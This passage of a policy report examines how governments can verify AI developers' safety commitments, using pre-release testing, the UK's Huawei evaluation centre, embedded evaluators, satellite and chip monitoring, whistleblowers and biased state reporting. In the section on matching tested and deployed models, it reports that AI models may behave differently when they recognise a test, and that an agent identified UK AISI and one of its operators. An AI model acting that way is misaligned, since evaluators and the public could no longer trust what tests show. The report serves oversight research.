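A developer that chooses the tests, or sees them in advance, can prepare its model for them. A government is therefore better off using its own tests, as UK AISI did in July with its own simulated networks.

The agreement also needs to allow enough time and computing power. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability it measures, so a tester with little computing power may underestimate a model. Testers also need time for repeated attempts. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of UK AISI's ten attempts, so a tester with time for only three could easily have seen none succeed.

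The right to publish also matters, because a government without it can use a result in its own decisions but can't warn other governments or use the result to support a public accusation. UK AISI published the July incident under its own name and identified both models. Its post on Astra came out on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, and until then people outside the arrangement had to rely on OpenAI's account of the independent tests.

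In a voluntary arrangement, the developer can end the access by not sending its next model. When most of the Bletchley Park developers were slow to give the access they had promised, the British government could not penalize them. This is the weakest of the terms for a government that wants to check promises over several years.

### The Huawei centre

Britain had a more formal arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, whose products British phone companies used in networks that the whole country depended on. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists looked for security flaws in those products. Huawei owned and funded the centre and supplied the source code. The staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018, had to pass Developed Vetting, the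 clearance that members of the British intelligence services hold.

In 2013, the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre as a "self-policing arrangement". It wanted people from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to staff the centre, or at the very least stronger oversight (Information Age, *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*). The National Security Adviser reviewed the centre that year (UK Government, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, 2013). An oversight board began work in early 2014, but Huawei still owned the centre.

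The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Members aimed for consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if they disagreed. The government also paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering in the centre's work. The auditors found only minor problems, but their audit did not cover the quality of the technical testing.

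In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this, for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the centre's staff.

One reason was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. Huawei resent the code in full by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The board's confidence in 2016 may therefore have rested partly on incomplete code.

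The other reason concerned the build process, which turns the source code that people read into a binary, the instructions that machines run. HCSEC's specialists read the source code, but the British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. To check that the source code matched what the networks ran, the centre had to build its own binary from it and compare the result with Huawei's. If the two binaries matched, apart from explainable differences, the specialists had read the right code. A mismatch might come from a different version of a software tool or from something that Huawei had added after the inspection.

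Huawei could not reliably produce the same binary twice. According to the board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools gave different results from the same input. The centre matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks did not have.

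| Board's report | Matching the inspected code to the running code | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One product matched, not yet in use | Limited |
| 2019 | That product still not in use; checks on other trial products unfinished | Limited |
| 2020 | Eight builds matched, as a special project | Limited |
| 2021 | Eight builds met the standard during 2020; Huawei promised the same for all official releases sold to British carriers from December 2020 | Expected to improve under a new telecoms security law |

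A match would not have shown that the code was safe. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The problems with the build process also look like poor engineering, but they would have made deliberate tampering harder to find.

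The centre checked process commitments, which testers of AI models can rarely do. Its staff examined the source code and found that Huawei was breaking its own internal rules for secure programming, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei had also announced it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve how it wrote software. The board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities and judged it by the resulting products. One product that had been through the programme still had significant vulnerabilities.

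Visits to Huawei's sites also helped. Around the time of a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, the NCSC found that Huawei was not properly managing some security-critical third-party software. The makers' existing support for that software would end in 2020, but Huawei planned to support many products containing it for longer.

### Where the Huawei agreement was weak

Huawei sold slightly different software to each customer. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four British operators. Huawei said all five belonged to a global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on inspections in other countries.

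Some difficulties arose from the agreement itself. The NCSC was supposed to decide alone which products the centre examined, but a contractual matter limited that choice in 2020. The centre's director also ran it under a letter of authority from Huawei. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, the letter expired on 20 December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it. Hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests that year. The board found no harm to the centre's work from the late hardware, but a less cooperative company could have used any of these problems to slow an inspection.

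Huawei also had a reason to be wary of its inspectors. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei while the British side dealt with the risk, as it did in 2019. This is sensible for a network's defender, but it meant that Huawei was paying for a centre that could tell an intelligence agency about a flaw in its products before telling Huawei. An AI developer might hesitate to accept the same terms.

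The most serious damage came from a third country, the United States, which put Huawei and its British subsidiary, including the centre, under trade restrictions in 2019. The restrictions made it harder for the centre to get testing tools, and Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running. By then the NCSC had advised operators to stop buying some Huawei products, because tighter American rules would make it harder to provide assurance about them. In July 2020 the British government decided that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. UK AISI's access to American laboratories could be just as exposed to a decision by the American government.

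### Matching the tested model to the one customers use

An inspector of AI models faces a different form of the problem that arose with Huawei, and part of it is easier. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short fingerprint, which in practice changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. If UK AISI recorded the fingerprint of the weights it had tested, someone with access to OpenAI's servers could run the same calculation on the weights there and see whether the fingerprints matched.

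That person would need access to the developer's servers, though, because a closed AI model stays in its developer's data centre. Huawei's compiled software was at least in Britain, on equipment in the phone companies' own networks.

Fingerprints also change for innocent reasons. A company may compress the weights to save money or correct a small fault after release, and each time the fingerprint will differ from the one on record. The inspector then has to repeat the tests or take the company's word that the change was harmless. If a company updates its model every few weeks, the inspector could easily fall behind. Huawei's many versions similarly added to the centre's work.

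The same weights can also behave differently for different customers, because the service adds filters and hidden instructions to the model. OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users it has flagged as possibly high-risk. A government tester who sends hundreds of dangerous requests from an ordinary account looks a lot like such a user, so the tester might be measuring a stricter version than most people get.

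An inspector without access to the servers can compare answers. Suppose the tested copy refuses a borderline request 50 per cent of the time and the public version refuses it 60 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the number of answers needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

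The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen false-alarm and detection rates. The inspector can easily ask a question 384 times, but would need about 39,000 answers from each version if the refusal rates differed by only one percentage point.

Even a clear difference would not prove that the company had swapped the model, since a filter could cause it. If the answers matched, the inspector would know only that the versions behave alike on those requests. The public version could still have a hidden trigger phrase.

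Tests can also be a poor guide to how the public model behaves, even when the weights are identical, because a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite the institute's initial countermeasures, and had also identified one of the human operators. Huawei's inspectors did not face this problem, because source code cannot detect an inspection.

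Checking how the developer trained the model is harder still. HCSEC could try to rebuild Huawei's software from its source code, but an inspector could hardly retrain a frontier model to confirm that the developer had removed dangerous material from the training data as promised. Retraining would cost far too much, and small differences in the order in which the chips do their arithmetic could produce different weights anyway.

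Much of this would be easier for an inspector based in the laboratory, who could check the servers without warning and ask engineers what had changed since the last test. Attestation, in which the hardware keeps a tamper-evident record of what it ran, might eventually replace some of these checks.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing inspectors in AI laboratories in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with the same access as an employee and follow models through training. Checkpoints would apply when a model showed particular dangerous capabilities, and the evaluator could test whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold.

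This access would cover the period that other methods miss. The evaluator could see whether the company ran its promised tests before release and examine models that it never releases. An evaluator who read the incident log every week would also have a fair chance of noticing something like the Medicare breach in under 83 days, if the company had found it.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", an endorsement that does not commit his company to anything.

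Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly named an evaluator or a starting date since then. Each signatory of the White House Accord is due to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, which is the nearest thing to a next step, but the accord does not require the auditor to work in the laboratory while the company trains a model.

The Huawei centre suggests that embedded evaluators could be useful even if the company pays them. Huawei paid the centre's staff, and they kept finding flaws that embarrassed the company. But the British government vetted the staff, and the board published the main findings every year. An evaluator whom the company can choose and dismiss, and who reports only to the company, would have much less freedom.

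The pledges, as reported, do not specify whether a foreign government's evaluators could take part. UK AISI would be an obvious candidate, since it already tests both companies' models before release and announced an office in San Francisco in 2024. The US government might object, however. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a British official might need permission to see parts of a laboratory's work.

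A Chinese official would have almost no chance of getting a staff pass. In his essay, Amodei also calls for blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights, and a company worried about theft will not give that access to a rival government's employee. Western governments cannot expect a place at DeepSeek either, because China's rules do not give independent evaluators a right to one.

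Most governments would have to rely on another government's evaluator for information, and they have not all negotiated the same right to it. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models as well as research. UK AISI's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart covers good practice in testing and the sharing of research findings, but UK AISI's summary of it does not mention access to models.

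## Monitoring chips, power and people from a distance

A government can observe some signs of AI training from abroad without the developer's cooperation, because training a large model takes a building full of chips, which needs electricity, cooling and staff. States have long used satellites, sensors and intercepts to observe each other without consent, and arms-control agreements call these methods national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to AI and listed five methods: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Later work adds intelligence collection and checks on cloud companies' customers.

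Wasil and his co-authors looked for ways to detect secret data centres and forbidden training runs under a future treaty. Developers' current commitments mostly concern tests, thresholds and security, which are much harder to observe from a distance.

### Finding a data centre and measuring it

An AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, on the roof or beside the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts look for that equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, and estimate how much heat the units can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so this gives a figure for the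 power of the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A calculation from the water flow in a permit document gives about 212 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is good for a method that needs nobody's permission, but the real accuracy may be somewhat worse because the analysts tuned the model partly on the data they used to test it. They can also misidentify equipment. They first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

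The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear in the image. Epoch AI's analysts used these smears, along with water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside, to judge which buildings were running. They could not see the chips, so they inferred the chip models from what Huawei had available at the time.

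Finding a site in the first place is harder. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most sites in the database are American. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which charts the data, counts three Chinese sites among 86. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little information is available.

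Researchers disagree about how small a data centre satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even those may look too generic to find unless analysts already know where to look. The lower figure might hold for a state with its own satellites and many analysts. Epoch AI often starts from a news story or company announcement, which a secret site would not have, so its 46 per cent figure is weak evidence of how many hidden sites a government would find.

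Infrared images could help find hidden data centres. Wasil and colleagues thought them particularly promising because an operator can hide equipment more easily than heat, although it could build underground or pump the heat into a lake. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 metres in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of working data centres as a subject for future research, so their usefulness remains largely a guess.

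Electricity data would be more direct than counting fans. A government could spy on the grid to learn how much energy reaches a site. If it also knew which chips were inside and how fully the software used them, it could estimate the number of operations roughly. An operator could defeat this by putting the data centre inside a power station. Normal variation in power use also makes the estimate less precise, since Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average.

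### What a training run looks like from outside

Suppose a company promises not to use more than 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model, which is 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Assume that it has chips capable of 10^15 operations a second and keeps them at 40 per cent of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations

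Dividing 5 × 10^26 by this number gives about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, they need roughly 200 MW, before the 20 to 50 per cent that cooling and other overheads add. The same calculation for smaller runs gives:

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
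| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW |

The largest run needs more power than the whole Horinger site has now, and the middle one needs about as much as a single building there, so a satellite could detect either. The smallest run, at the EU's threshold, needs less than 10 MW, which is an optimistic estimate of the smallest load a satellite could detect. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on just 2,048 chips.

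Working backwards from a building to a training run is less exact. If an analyst estimates 200 MW and the true figure is within a factor of 1.4, the site has between 143 and 280 MW. In 100 days it could perform between 3.5 × 10^26 and 6.9 × 10^26 operations, so the analyst could not tell whether the developer could break its promise there in that time. The estimate also depends on the chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An analyst who assumed 1.4 kilowatts would estimate that the site had the equivalent of 121,000 H100s instead of 81,000.

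Even an exact count of chips would not show how they are used. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference (running finished models for users), with no current plans to train on them. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and photographs of the site's roof could not confirm how the chips are used.

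Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that one of these chips does about half the work of an H100. At that rate, and with the same 40 per cent use, DeepSeek's chips could complete the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about six months if the company changed its mind. The cooling fans would run whether or not it did, so watching them would not reveal the change.

Power use might offer a clue to what the chips are doing, because training and inference load them differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of its earlier work, suggests that verifiers could learn to recognise the patterns if they first had temporary access to sample workloads at the site. A foreign government watching from a distance has no such samples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the longer study behind the digest,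 describes this kind of classification as difficult against a state that wants to disguise its work.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes nearly all of them. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government can compare the makers' sales with customs records to estimate how many chips reached each country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a public database of this kind, which combines customs figures with estimates of domestic production.

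Sales records show more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. The example run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need about 3 per cent of those 4.5 million chips.

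Smuggled chips do not appear correctly in the records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing capacity. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end would be enough for two of the largest runs in the table at once.

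The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Indictments and news investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators found 80 per cent of the diverted chips, the total would be about 350,000, and if they found 10 per cent it would be 2.8 million, before any correction for false allegations. To narrow the range, the researchers also estimated the total from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold. The two estimates were fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000, which is some reassurance, although a few of the same cases appear in both.

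One of the larger cases shows how a government could use trade records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed only about 86,000. The gap of roughly 50,000 chips gives investigators a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the chips went to China or show what anyone did with them.

Customs records also miss chips that never cross a border, such as Huawei chips that go from a Chinese factory to Horinger. The more tightly Washington restricts Nvidia, the more reason Chinese developers have to buy Huawei chips.

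### Rented computers and large payments

A developer does not need to own a data centre, or even use one in its own country. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent a supercomputer over the internet, so its location does not establish who uses it. A Chinese company can generally rent advanced chips in Malaysia without breaking American export rules, and the smuggling estimate does not include these rentals.

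ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* proposes a "Know Your Customer" rule for cloud companies, like the one that makes banks check who opens an account. The companies would have to identify their customers and record how much computing each one buys. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses computing power.

Such a rule would let a government link a customer's name to an amount of computing, which satellites cannot do. The largest run in the table takes 145,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or about 350 million chip-hours. A cloud company would notice an order of that size. But if the developer split it among ten companies under ten names, each would see about 35 million chip-hours from what looked like an ordinary large customer. The cloud companies would still not know whether the customer had tested the resulting model. The rule would also bind only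 companies within the government's reach, so Britain, for example, could not impose it in Kuala Lumpur.

Payments also leave traces. A new data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's cost model, so a 200 MW site would cost about $7.6 billion. Banks would see payments on that scale, and Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring them to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. But shell companies can disguise the buyer, and renting chips would make the payments smaller. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the largest run would cost around $700 million, spread over several months of cloud bills.

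### Promises that monitoring can and cannot check

Remote monitoring works well when a promise concerns something outdoors. In 2024 xAI obtained permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but by April 2025 photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a satellite image could have revealed the same breach. The organisation also checked a claim by Khazna, a builder in the United Arab Emirates, that the steel structures of its new data centre were complete in April 2025. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", a common problem with vague promises.

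None of the commitments described at the start of this report limits the size of a training run, but if a company did promise such a limit, chips and power would be relevant evidence. They could more easily show that the company had kept its promise than that it had broken it. A developer with access to only 2,900 chips would need nearly 14 years for the largest run in the table, so a government that was sure of the number could rule out a breach. To be sure, it would have to know that the developer had no other chips, whether smuggled, domestic or rented. A developer with 145,000 chips could have broken the limit, but it could also have used them to answer customers' questions.

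A declared pause in training is also hard to verify from a distance, because a company that stopped training would probably use its idle chips to earn money serving customers. Suppose a site's cooling fans would keep running in 95 per cent of honest pauses and in every dishonest one. Seeing them run would then raise an estimated 20 per cent chance of cheating to only about 21 per cent. A cold site would be much stronger evidence that nobody was training there, but the company could be training somewhere else.

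Infrequent images can also miss a training run. The published timeline for Horinger has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, a gap of 267 days, and a 100-day training run could start and finish in that time. A government with its own satellites would take images more often, though clouds would still obscure some of them.

Remote monitoring has almost no value for verifying most process commitments. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities takes far less computing than training it and happens inside the same buildings, so satellite images can't distinguish a company that tests carefully for a month from one that releases its model untested. Remote monitoring also can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do.

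Even these limited inferences are becoming weaker because developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Each group would use about 7 MW, so a developer could spread the largest run in the table across 29 sites, each under the 10 MW limit. In satellite images, the sites would look like fairly ordinary buildings. They would have to exchange a lot of data, though, which would slow the work and might attract an intelligence agency's attention.

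The computing needed for a given ability also falls as training methods improve. If it halved every year, a model that needs 200 MW today would need about 6 MW in five years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as this happens. They think tracking new chips from the factory holds up better, because each chip has a record regardless of how many a developer needs. But that requires chipmakers' cooperation, which the United States could perhaps compel and most countries could not.

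### People who know

Employees who ran the tests, or were told to skip them, can provide information that satellites can't. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among six main layers of verification, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. It is unclear how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

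A small calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose 50 employees know that a company skipped its tests, and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40 per cent

If only five people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which is optimistic because the same threat of prosecution could silence all of them. A company that wants to hide something can also limit how many people know about it.

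Governments can try to raise the 1 per cent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2018 it awarded $83 million to three people whose information led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch over its misuse of customers' money. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, along with anonymous reporting channels and legal support. Accepting a reward from a foreign state is dangerous, because the employee's own government may regard it as payment for spying. A defector who has already left the country is safer, but their knowledge of the company becomes more outdated each month.

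Insiders' reports also need checking. A dismissed engineer may exaggerate, and a hostile government could send someone with a false story. Honest insiders can also be wrong, especially when they say that something did not happen. An engineer who says that nobody tested the model may not have known about a team in another building. An engineer who ran a test, saw a dangerous result and watched the company release the model anyway is a much better witness, particularly if they have dated files.

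Intelligence agencies can intercept a developer's messages or break into its network. This could let them obtain test logs and incident records that the developer would otherwise have to hand over, but they often get only fragments. For example, a message telling staff to leave out the biology tests might refer to one early version that the company never released. If an agency did copy the logs, it would also learn something about how well the company guards its systems.

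A government also has more to lose by spying on an ally than on a rival. Britain depends on American companies for access to models before release, and would risk losing that access if it were caught reading their e-mail.

### The difficulty of publishing what a source revealed

A government that learns of a breach this way may be unable to show how it knows. Suppose it obtains an internal memo that went to 40 people at the company. If it quotes the memo, the company learns that one of those 40 talked, or that someone is reading their messages. If the government later quotes a second memo and only three people received both, it has come close to naming its source. The source could go to prison, and the government would learn nothing more from that company.

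In April 1986 President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by disclosing the dates and substance of Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. The details made his case more convincing, but Libya reportedly changed its codes afterwards. Likewise, when a government accuses an AI company, a date, file name or exact test score lets outsiders check the accusation but also helps the company work out where the information came from.

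Officials therefore often publish only their conclusion, such as that a developer released a model it knew to be dangerous. The public then has to decide how far to trust the government, and past intelligence errors give it reason to hesitate. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to collect national intelligence alone, but they count it as a disadvantage that others find it harder to verify. Showing the evidence privately to a few allies helps only those allies, provided they keep it secret.

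Sometimes a government can replace secret evidence with public evidence. If a defector gives the location of an undeclared data centre, officials can buy and publish a commercial satellite image of it, and anyone who doubts them can buy the same image. This works for buildings and, to some extent, for chips, where trade records may be available, but not for a skipped test, which no commercial image would show.

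A regulator with powers like the European Commission's might use a secret tip to decide what to ask for. If an ally told it privately that a company had tested a model only after release, it could demand the dated test logs. If the company sent the real logs, the regulator could base its finding on them and never mention the tip. If the company sent false ones, the regulator would have strong grounds for suspicion but might be unable to prove the lie without exposing the person who revealed the late testing.

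## How a state's interests shape its report

A government that publishes a finding about a foreign developer usually wants something from it, such as support for a ban, more customers for its own companies or a stronger position in trade talks. The finding may still be true, but officials decide whom to test, what to measure, what to compare the results with and when to publish, and they can tilt the outcome with each decision without saying anything false. CAISI publishes enough about its evaluations of Chinese models for an outsider to follow many of these decisions.

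### The order to evaluate Chinese models

The White House decided whom to test. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's announcement of the first evaluation. The plan specifically calls for checking the models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI also has to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' systems have security flaws or spread "malign foreign influence".

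The order does not cover all foreign developers. Like Zhipu, the French company Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments and had no safety policy in METR's survey, but the plan does not direct CAISI to evaluate French models. A count of CAISI's warnings by country would therefore make China look like the source of the danger, regardless of how the models compared.

CAISI also tests American models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model can ask for a say over what CAISI publishes, but DeepSeek has no such say because CAISI can download its weights.

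*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 named the Chinese models but not the top American models it compared them with. Near the end of the assessment, UK AISI and CAISI report that the two most capable closed models completed the simulated corporate attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. The most dangerous models in the test were therefore probably American, but a reader can't tell which companies made them. There may be a good reason for leaving them unnamed. The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have, so naming the models could have given a false impression of what customers can do with them.

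### Choosing what to measure

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST lists this result beside those on jailbreaks and hijacked agents, under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks". But DeepSeek made no safety commitment about such narratives, and a chatbot that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan is a different kind of problem from an agent that hands over users' passwords. The result may well still be useful to some readers, such as a newspaper in Taipei choosing a chatbot.

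NIST's summary gives no score for how often the models repeat misleading claims by the American government. A Chinese laboratory could build the same kind of test from the American government's talking points, and American models would probably do worse on it than Chinese ones.

Another objection to private benchmarks is that a government could fill them with tasks that suit its own companies' models, and nobody outside could prove it. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI answers that it committed to all its benchmarks in advance. It also published its statistical method and a table of all the scores.

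CAISI's answer addresses the worry that it ran many benchmarks and kept the ones that DeepSeek failed. It does less to address the worry that someone chose a favourable set in advance, because people who work with these models every day can often guess which tasks will suit which model. CAISI also points to no dated public list that would let outsiders confirm the commitment. Its table includes every result, but one of its charts shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report beside only those from CAISI's set on which V4 Pro lags, and a journalist in a hurry will probably copy the chart.

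An official could truthfully cite the same benchmark results to alarm or to reassure. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, and the best Anthropic model 83.4. Measured by marks lost, the gap is 14 per cent (18.9 against 16.6). DeepSeek's model also came sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

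### The reference model and the price

In September 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". NIST based this on a comparison with one American model, which cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identifies the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

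Seven months later CAISI reported the opposite about a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. Both reports could be right, because the companies had released new models and set new prices in between.

CAISI explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini by excluding American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. A critic could say that this rule favours the American side, because it excludes expensive American models that would have made DeepSeek look cheap. CAISI could reply that a careful buyer would also look for the cheapest model that is good enough. DeepSeek won most of the comparisons even under this rule, which makes the result more convincing.

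The choice of tasks can also decide which model looks cheaper. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output for V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. A task that needs 100,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output from either model would cost about 24 cents with V4 Pro and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

A longer version of the task might require the agent to reread 2 million tokens that the developer has cached. DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million cached tokens, while OpenAI charged 7.5 cents. The totals become about 27 cents for V4 Pro and 32 cents for GPT-5.4 mini, so DeepSeek's model becomes the cheaper one. An evaluator who wanted to make either model look cheaper could do so by choosing short tasks or long ones.

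Capability comparisons also depend on the reference model. NIST's 2025 summary compares DeepSeek V3.1 with the best American model, which beat it on almost every benchmark. But in the scores that CAISI published in December 2025, V3.1 did better than gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks and worse on the two hacking ones. The first comparison is more useful to a company that only wants the most capable model, and the second to one that needs to download a model and run it on its own servers, though that company would also have to consider that V3.1 is much larger than gpt-oss.

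### What the tests found and what politicians said

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, heads the department that includes CAISI. His statement that "American AI dominates" appears near the top of NIST's 2025 announcement, before the findings. The table separates three technical results from what politicians said about them.

| Model tested | Technical finding | Political statement |
|---|---|---|
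| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | The best American model led on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking | Lutnick: "American AI dominates", and relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Far behind the best American models on a small set of preliminary hacking tests; completed one simulated attack in ten attempts | Lutnick: the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI" |
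| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model for hacking so far | Chairmen of two House committees: Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity |

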